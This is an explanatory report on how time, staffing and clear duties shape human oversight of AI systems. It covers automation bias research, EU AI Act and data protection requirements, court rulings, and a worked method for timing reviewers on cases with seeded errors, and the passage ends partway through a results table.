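# Time, staffing and clear duties in human oversight of AI systems

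## What oversight teams do and what they depend on

Human oversight of an AI system is the deliberate, assigned work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce risk. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's doctor is doing this work. So is an engineer who notices, over a month of scans, that the system has become worse at finding strokes. European Union law requires this oversight for high-risk AI systems, and many organisations provide it even when the law doesn't require them to. Overseers can catch errors only if they have enough time for each case, enough colleagues for the volume of cases, and a clear duty and authority to act.

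Much of the vocabulary comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Its framework grew out of a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers tried to agree on what oversight is. Gaube and colleagues call oversight "deliberate" because somebody has to assign it. An organisation can't count on a clerk happening to spot a mistake. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the AI fails. Finding its errors is harder, and correcting the wrong outputs while leaving the right ones alone is the hardest.

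A hypothetical agency uses an AI to read each application from the public and recommend a decision. Human reviewers receive 1,200 cases a day and can accept, change or reject the recommendation. The agency issues no decision on those cases until a reviewer has acted. One extra minute per case adds 20 hours of work a day.

### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals that something is wrong. For example, when the agency's AI has read an applicant's yearly income as a monthly figure, the reviewer can find the mistake only if the original document is on the screen. The reviewer must also know that the figure affects the outcome and look at the document long enough to notice the mismatch, which is the step that time affects most directly.

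An overseer can intervene by overruling a single output, halting a process, passing a case to someone more senior, or having the system retrained. Intervening requires permission, skill and willingness, and willingness depends partly on how much time and effort it takes. If the agency's reviewers must spend ten minutes filling in forms to reject a recommendation but can accept it with one click, they always have a reason not to reject it, even though they have the power to.

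### Three layers of oversight

The framework divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight checks single outputs as they occur, systemic oversight checks behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues apply the framework to an AI tool that looks for bleeding and signs of stroke in head scans. The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability, and moves urgent-looking scans up the queue.

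| Layer | Who sits in it | What they watch | What they can do | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting the scans | Each AI output, set against the image and the patient's history | Ignore, correct or override the output; start an urgent referral | Time pressure, interruptions, high workload |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Clusters of overrides, changes in alert rates, incident reports, often weekly or monthly | Restrict or suspend the tool; order updates or retraining; change protocols | Limited resources, dependence on the vendor, poor IT |
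| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | Require retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification | Limits of jurisdiction, slow updating of rules |

A radiologist who catches a bleed that an AI tool missed protects that patient but doesn't change the tool. If the tool misses bleeds mainly in images from one new scanner, someone reading one scan at a time will have trouble seeing the pattern and may lack the authority to act on it. Information therefore has to move between the layers of oversight. For example, the radiologist might report the missed bleed, the safety team might find nineteen others like it, and the clinical lead might then suspend the tool for that scanner.

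The invented agency, too, has staffed only one layer if it hires reviewers but gives nobody the job of studying which recommendations they reject. It can need fewer posts by letting one person work in two layers, since Gaube and colleagues describe roles rather than individuals. They also apply the scheme to hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery.

### The four conditions of effective oversight

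A person can occupy the right post and still achieve nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold together:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
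- Epistemic access: the person knows enough to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, this condition fails.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the other interests involved.

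All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. This should worry managers, because a reviewer who never had time to open the file lacked epistemic access and so, on this account, isn't responsible for missing what was in it.

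Lack of time damages epistemic access, because a reviewer with a few seconds can't learn enough to judge the case. In extreme cases it also removes causal power, because the chance to override passes before anyone can act. Lack of staff reduces self-control in the sense above, because the same 1,200 cases fall on fewer people and exhaust them. Unclear duties also damage epistemic access, because they leave a reviewer unsure whether they may reject a recommendation. Conflicting duties damage intentions. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on cases closed per hour has a reason to want the quick answer.

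These links are mostly conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that some of them need considerable empirical research. Real cases tend to combine them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, describes a profiling system that Poland's public employment services used from 2014 to 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to overrule it. But that power had little effect in practice, because advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overruling. Because these problems occurred together, the case can't show which did the most harm.

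### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

People use "human in the loop" for arrangements that need quite different numbers of staff. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these arrangements by whether the output would happen without the person. In some, nothing goes out until someone approves it. In others, the system carries on by default, and someone can stop it or change what it does. When staff are absent or asleep, a process that needs approval stops, but a supervised process keeps running with nobody watching.

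The approval workload grows in proportion to the number of cases. If an agency has too few reviewers, either the queue grows or the checks get shorter, and shorter checks are much harder to notice from outside. Supervision requires someone to be alert and on duty whenever the system runs, even when nothing happens for hours, and that person must be able to react before harm occurs.

Reviewing afterwards is easier to fit to the staff available, because the organisation can choose a sample and a schedule. But it comes too late for anyone a wrong decision has already hurt, and can only improve later decisions. (Baum and Laux count reviewing a batch before its release as real-time work with a delay, since the team can still change the result.) Appeals also take staff time. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne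 Lauber-Rönsberg lists examining an output after someone has contested it as a separate form of human involvement.

An oversight arrangement can also change without anyone redesigning it. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its programming agent, tend to stop approving each step and let the agent work for long stretches, but interrupt it more often. Those users have moved from approving to supervising, so a staffing plan based on the number of approvals would no longer describe their work.

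Baum and Laux go further, arguing that approval alone is not oversight. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is necessary to the process but checks nothing. By their definition, an overseer must have systematic preparation and a real opportunity to monitor and intervene. One person can hold both roles, as the radiologist and the agency's reviewers do, but the roles conflict because approving cases keeps the work moving, while overseeing the AI requires some distance from it. If an organisation can't separate the roles, Baum and Laux suggest putting an independent person in the systemic or compliance layer.

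The meaning of "oversight" also varies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures before or during use, and applies "oversight" mainly to governance and to review afterwards. Two policies that both promise "human oversight" may therefore promise different work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine failed to flag. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because it then makes sense to focus on other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A reviewer at the agency who has just seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a problem with the next one.

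Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell less far, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

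Other experiments find much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. The tasks and counting methods differ too much for a direct comparison, so an agency can't assume that a rate from any of these studies holds for its own reviewers.

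There is little evidence that more time reduces automation bias. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors more severe, and there were perhaps too few cases to detect a difference. The evidence that effort matters is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The agency should therefore consider how much work it takes to reject a suggestion, as well as how much time is allowed per case.

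### What good staffing cannot supply

Oversight depends on time, staff and clear duties. Langer and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl participants considered organisational conditions necessary for oversight to work, but not oversight in themselves. A team can have all three and still lack information. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons why a reviewer misses a failure. The reviewer may simply slip, in which case a further review can help, or may not understand the system well enough to recognise that kind of failure, in which case more review of the same sort doesn't help. If the agency's screens showed only the AI's summary of each application, reviewers would learn little more from spending an hour on a case than from spending a minute.

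A team can also lack power. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group. More members or longer meetings would not have let the group change how the algorithm was applied because, as the EDPS notes, it had no power to do so.

Overseers may never learn whether their work has any effect, and a reviewer who sees no result from careful checking has less reason to continue it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and had a fair amount of freedom in how they did it. But they disliked the repetition and remained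 unsure whether their feedback mattered, even after the researchers redesigned the interface. This evidence is limited because the group was small, the setting was low-stakes, and the system took in the tutors' feedback only once.

Adding people can make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination brought gains where the AI had not outperformed the humans. This is a demanding comparison, since an organisation often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better. Average accuracy also differs from success at preventing rare, serious harm. Even so, if the agency's AI is more accurate than its reviewers on routine files, the reviewers add an error each time they reject a correct recommendation.

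Oversight also cannot make up for a bad system. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS warns against treating human oversight as a "silver bullet". It advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until its makers have dealt with the risks. If the agency's reviewers had good reason to reject a third of the 1,200 recommendations every day, the agency would need to fix its AI before hiring more reviewers.

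## What the law requires of time, staff and authority

Two sets of European rules affect how an oversight team works. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that use them. Data protection law regulates decisions about individual people, and much of it depends on whether a human really took part in the decision. Neither sets a number of minutes per case or a ratio of reviewers to cases.

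### What the provider builds and the deployer supplies

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. If the invented agency handles benefit applications, its AI is high-risk, even if the agency employs reviewers. The European Commission takes this view in draft guidance, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) summarizes this view as meaning that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption".

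Article 14 covers the provider's part. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

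- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Most of this concerns the screen, the controls and the documentation. The provider of the agency's AI could meet much of the list by showing the applicant's original documents beside each recommendation and making the reject button work, but it doesn't control whether a reviewer has time to open the documents. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 sets a number of people only for remote biometric identification, which, with some exceptions, two people must separately confirm before anyone acts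 on it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" is the closest the Act comes to mentioning time or colleagues, and the Act doesn't define it. A lawyer could argue that a reviewer with forty seconds per case and nobody to consult lacks the necessary support. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

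If the agency has ten trained reviewers, each with seven working hours a day for cases, they can spend three and a half minutes on each of the 1,200 cases. Forty reviewers could spend fourteen minutes on each. The Act sets no numerical limit, so neither arrangement breaks one.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system. If those instructions specified eight minutes for checking a recommendation, an agency that allowed two would struggle to show that it was following them. The Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to state a checking time, so a buyer who wants one should ask for it before signing the contract.

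Some of the deployer's duties create work for people other than the reviewers. The deployer must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Much of this is systemic oversight, which the agency also has to assign to somebody.

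### When the rules apply, and what is still in draft

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement explains. The postponement came in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the regulation to 8 July 2026 and its publication to 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The current dates, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline confirmed in an October 2026 update, are:

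| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as the agency's | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws regulate | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments changed the dates but not the staffing duty. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still has the same sentence about competence, training, authority and support.

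Commission guidelines have not filled the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, cover which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance duties was to follow.

Technical standards may go further. The EU has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write "harmonised" standards for the Act. A high-risk system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The first of these standards, which covers quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

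One of the unfinished standards is about human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August 2026 as the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has clauses titled "Reaction timeframe", "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments", and others on testing for automation bias and on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If the final standard keeps these clauses, it could become the first official text under the Act to address overload explicitly. But the presumption of conformity applies to the AI system, so even a finished standard wouldn't prove that a particular deployer had employed enough people. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

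Few outsiders can follow this drafting closely. DIN took comments on the European draft until 7 October and charges at least €105.20 for a copy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies write these texts. Her request matters for staffing because the detail missing from Article 26, if it comes at all, may come from a standards committee.

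Public bodies and some other deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 requires them to describe in it how they will implement human oversight. The European Commission's notice *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the Commission has been consulting on a questionnaire for the assessment. That questionnaire could also easily include a question about reviewer numbers and minutes per case. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires providers to allocate human resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

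### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Organisations that want to stay outside the article therefore have a reason to add a person to the process, and regulators have to tell real involvement from a formality. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required more than a "token gesture" and said the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

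In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a court might treat an AI's recommendation as the decision if human reviewers almost always followed it because they had no time to do otherwise.

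The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) revised its guidance after Parliament changed the law in 2025. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft of 31 March, defines a decision as "solely" automated when it has no meaningful human involvement. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* describes the required involvement as active and "not tokenistic". According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, reviewers must act while the decision can still change, "have the ability to alter the outcome", understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account.

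Burges Salmon adds that this must happen for every decision, and that "ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient". This directly affects workload. Under UK rules, if the agency let the AI decide all 1,200 cases and had reviewers check a sample of 200, the other 1,000 would be automated decisions. These could still be lawful, but the agency would have to tell applicants about the decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

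The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is more direct about time. It warned in its 2025 consultation notice, which appears in PrivacyWeb's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*, that an employee "hindered by time constraints", or by an unclear system, can affect the outcome. It added that human intervention "should not only have a symbolic function". The authority issued its final guidance on 23 July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A reviewer can't do that by reading the AI's summary, so the requirement implies a certain amount of time, though it doesn't specify how much. The consultation text, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens'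 *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court decisions and discussions with other European authorities, which may give the approach some influence outside the Netherlands.

The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, cautioned in its 2025 paper against relying on "simply adding a human within the decision-making process". The paper's most concrete example on workload and authority is the case of Poland's overloaded employment advisers.

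For someone setting up a team, the ICO draft is the most useful source on when a review must happen and how many decisions it must cover. The Dutch notice is the best one to cite in an argument about time. All three regulators would reject a reviewer who can only click "approve", but none of them says whether three and a half minutes is enough.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had made decisions about them, and the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Some of the drivers had lost access to their Uber accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud.

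Uber argued that those decisions were not solely automated, because employees in its risk team had reviewed them. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and there was no evidence that they had spoken to the drivers before cutting them off.

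In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles in automated decisions about drivers.

The Uber ruling is a useful test for reviewers elsewhere because the company had a review team but lost when it could not prove enough about the team's work. To defend itself in a similar case, the agency would want a record of who reviewed an application, their training, what they looked at and whether they could have reached a different result. The court set no minimum review time, and a company with equally hurried reviewers but better records might have fared better. Still, a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on a case will rarely leave much evidence of having considered it.

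The financial stakes have grown since then. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

### The staffing figures that large platforms must publish

EU law does require some companies in another field to disclose how many people they employ to make decisions. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish, at least every six months, how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications and language skills, the training and support they receive, and the accuracy of automated moderation in each language.

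The breakdown by language matters because a platform might employ thousands of moderators but almost nobody who reads Estonian, and a total would not show this. Regulators and outsiders who see the figure for each language can ask about it without first proving that any particular decision was wrong.

A headcount doesn't show how many hours moderators work or how long they spend on each post, and a moderator who reads three languages may be counted three times. But platforms must also report how much content they moderate, so readers can at least compare that amount with the number of moderators.

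Deployers of high-risk AI have no equivalent duty. The agency must register its use of the system if it is a public authority, and it must tell applicants that it uses AI, but it doesn't have to publish how many reviewers it has. Under the platform rule, it would have to report how many people review applications in each language and how it trains them. It could add the daily caseload with little extra work, since it needs that number for planning.

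### Flexible duties or compliance on paper

Lawyers and practitioners disagree about whether the AI Act's general wording is a strength. Supporters argue that oversight work varies too much for a fixed time requirement. A radiologist reading a head scan needs a different amount of time from a clerk checking an income figure, and both amounts change when the AI or the screen improves. A legal minimum of five minutes would waste effort on simple files and might become the normal allowance for difficult ones. Article 14 avoids this by tying oversight to risk and context, and Article 26 by letting deployers organise their own resources.

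Some critics think the Act already demands too much, and on that view staffing ratios would add to the burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to overregulation and to excessive demands on high-risk systems, and regards the 2026 amendments as largely cosmetic changes that bought the EU time.

Others expect general wording to produce paperwork. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that "nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it". The complaint about enforcement goes too far, since the Act gives national authorities supervisory powers and provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover when deployers breach Article 26. But an inspector who thinks a team is too small has no figure to measure it against. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, the main professional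 association for privacy specialists, describes companies that point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a related weakness in how the Act divides responsibility. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but reviewers' working conditions also contribute to the bias, and deployers largely control those conditions. An agency's reviewers could all know about automation bias and still follow the AI because they have a long queue of cases. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and want both providers and deployers held to account.

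There is no evidence from the AI Act to settle the dispute yet, because the duties haven't started to apply. The nearest evidence comes from UK data protection law, which also relies on a general term, and it supports the sceptics. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO examined automated recruitment and found that many employers described their tools as only decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Some of those employers may have misunderstood the rule rather than dodged it, and clearer guidance could correct that misunderstanding.

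The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the objection to fixed ratios does not apply to requiring deployers to show their reasoning. A rule could let the agency choose three and a half minutes or fourteen, but require it to record how it chose the figure, what it assumed about the difficulty of the cases, and when it last checked. An inspector could then question the calculation. The present text makes such a record voluntary, so a careless agency can submit its organisational chart instead.

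## Setting the time needed for each case

European law leaves the number of minutes per case to the organisation, which can work it out by experiment. The organisation lists what a reviewer has to check, then times trained reviewers on realistic cases that contain known mistakes. It compares how many mistakes they catch at different speeds. The time required for a case is the shortest time in which trained reviewers catch enough mistakes to meet the set standard.

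### Listing the checks

The list should start from the errors the AI could make and state what a reviewer must do to find each one. Each check should be specific enough for a colleague to time, such as "compare the yearly income in the recommendation with the payslips" rather than "review the application".

At the invented agency, the list for an ordinary application comes to this:

| Step | Minutes |
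|---|---|
| Read the application and the AI's recommendation | 2.5 |
| Check the facts that matter against the original documents | 2 |
| Decide whether to accept, change or reject | 0.5 |
| Record the decision and the reasons | 1 |
| Total | 6 |

The agency will want the record made in the last step if an applicant goes to court, as Uber found. This step is easy to leave out because it doesn't help decide the case.

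One minute for recording is an average of two very different times. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes half a minute to record and rejecting one takes eight, because the reviewer has to explain why. If reviewers reject about 7% of recommendations, the average is about a minute. If the AI gets worse and they reject 14%, the average rises by about half a minute, which adds about 10 hours a day over 1,200 cases. The time required therefore depends partly on how good the AI is, so the agency should measure that time again whenever the system changes.

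### Timing reviewers on cases with known errors

Six minutes is still only an estimate. To test it, the agency takes past applications and deliberately adds mistakes, called seeded errors, to some of them. These should resemble the errors the AI really makes, including the subtle ones, or the trial will underestimate the time needed. They should also be fairly rare, because people who expect a mistake in every other file look harder than they would in normal work. The participants should be the reviewers who will do the job, after their training, rather than the form's designers, who already know where to look.

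The agency should set time limits for batches of cases rather than for individual cases. At an average of six minutes a case, a reviewer would get two hours for twenty cases, and could spend twelve minutes on one and three on another. This is also closer to how deadlines work in most offices, where the pressure comes from the total workload.

The agency's results might look like this, with 300 seeded errors at each pace. All the figures are invented, and the last column assumes that the AI gets 60 of the day's 1,200 recommendations wrong.

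| Average minutes per case | Seeded errors caught | Share caught | Wrong recommendations missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 171 | 57% | 26 |
| 4.5 | 234 | 78% | 13 |
| 6 | 282 | 94% | 4 |
| 8 | 285 | 95% | 3 |

If the agency has set a target of catching 90% of errors, six minutes is the shortest time it tested that meets it. The share of errors caught rises steeply with review time and then levels off. Going from 4.5 minutes to 6 adds 30 hours of work a day and catches nearly ten more errors a day, or about three hours per error. Going from 6 to 8 adds another 40 hours a day and catches three more errors in a working week, or more than 60 hours per error. The agency might still choose the longer time if a wrong refusal could make someone lose their home. The trial shows how much staff time a higher target would take, but somebody still has to decide what the target should be.

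Small trials are misleading. If reviewers caught 94 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 88%, which is below the target. If they caught 282 of 300, the same share, the plausible range would be roughly 91% to 96%, and somewhat wider in practice because a few weak reviewers can account for many of the misses. But if one case in ten contains a seeded error, a trial with 300 errors requires 3,000 reviews at each pace, or 300 hours at six minutes a case. The agency can save time by testing the paper estimate first and trying a faster pace only if reviewers pass comfortably.

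The agency also has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the 1,140 correct recommendations, they create about 23 new errors a day, compared with the 56 they remove.

Each reviewer should work at only one pace during the trial. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found that people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed. A reviewer who did the three-minute batch in the morning may therefore rush the six-minute batch in the afternoon, making six minutes look worse than it is.

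### The average case and the slow one

Planners should base staffing on the mean time per case, because the total work in a day is the number of cases multiplied by the mean. Suppose 80% of the agency's cases take 4.5 minutes and the other 20%, with thick files or foreign documents, take 12. The mean is 6 minutes, so 1,200 cases a day take 120 hours. A planner who used the typical time of 4.5 minutes would staff for only 90 hours, 30 too few each day.

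The time limit for a single case has to be longer than the mean, to leave room for slow cases. If the agency used its six-minute mean as a cap, 240 applicants a day whose files need twelve minutes would get only six. The harm would be hard to see, because the day's work would shrink from 120 hours to 96, and a manager looking at the timesheets might conclude that the team was too big.

The agency can set a better limit by using the trial to see how long reviewers took on the cases they got right. The limit should cover nearly all of those cases, which might mean perhaps 15 or 20 minutes. When time runs out, the case should stay open or go to someone more senior. If the system treats an unfinished check as an acceptance, the hardest files are the most likely to go through before anyone has finished reviewing them.

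### Time available against time required

Time available is what staffing and deadlines actually leave for a case. With ten reviewers, the agency has three and a half minutes per case. It needs six. At six minutes each, those ten people can properly check 700 cases a day, and the other 500 need 50 more hours of work from somewhere. (Turning those hours into posts takes further allowances for leave, breaks and busy days.)

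The nuclear industry has long compared the time available for a task with the time required, and it also attaches error rates to this comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the SPAR-H method to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a task. An analyst starts with a basic error rate, then multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training, procedures and the time available. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines the time factor by the margin, which is the time available minus the time required.

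The method separates diagnosis, which covers all the thinking, from action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The 2005 manual by Gertman and colleagues gives diagnosis a basic error rate of 1 in 100 and action a rate of 1 in 1,000. For work at a reactor that is running, its multipliers for time are:

| Level | Time available for diagnosis | Time available for action | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
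| Inadequate | Less than required | Less than required | None: failure is certain |
| Barely adequate | About two-thirds of nominal | About equal to the time required | 10 |
| Nominal | Nominal | Nominal, with a little to spare | 1 |
| Extra | One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 |
| Expansive | Over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 |

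A crew with barely enough time to diagnose a fault has a 1 in 10 chance of getting it wrong (0.01 × 10), and the same crew with extra time has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

The numbers illustrate how steeply errors can rise as spare time runs out, but an agency can't use them for AI review. The time thresholds alone make them unsuitable. A reviewer with 20 minutes for a six-minute case would not qualify for "extra" time, which starts at half an hour. A reviewer with five minutes for the same case would count as certain to fail, but would in fact get most cases right because most of the AI's recommendations are right. None of the eight factors specifically covers the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, which is the main hazard in this kind of work.

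Even within the nuclear industry, the origin of these figures is unclear. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* set out to trace them because the manual does not clearly explain where they came from. Whaley and colleagues themselves warn analysts against overly precise time estimates and concede that nobody can draw firm lines between nominal, extra and expansive time.

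Their advice on estimating the time required applies here much better. They tell analysts to count the time spent gathering information and getting permission from others, as well as making the decision. They also say to base the estimate on an average operator, or on a better-than-average one with a small but significant margin added. If an agency times its two quickest reviewers and adds no margin, most of the team won't be able to meet the estimate.

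They also suggest setting aside the time for action first and giving diagnosis whatever is left. At the agency, recording a decision takes a minute however rushed the reviewer is. Out of three and a half minutes per case, that leaves two and a half for reading, checking and deciding, which need five. Reviewers therefore have only half the time they need to reach a decision, a larger shortfall than the roughly two-fifths for the case as a whole.

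### What deadlines do to people's reliance on AI

The experiments don't establish a general relationship between the minutes allowed for a case and automation bias, so an agency still needs to run the trial. Their results also conflict on whether time pressure makes people follow AI more.

Swaroop and colleagues have some of the clearest evidence that it does. They asked people online to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's advice with the question, some had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, and a fourth group got a random mixture. Those under time pressure saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which turned red when it ran out but didn't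 stop them.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with half marks for choosing the second-best medicine.

| Help from the AI | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
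| None | n/a | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice shown with the question | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 |

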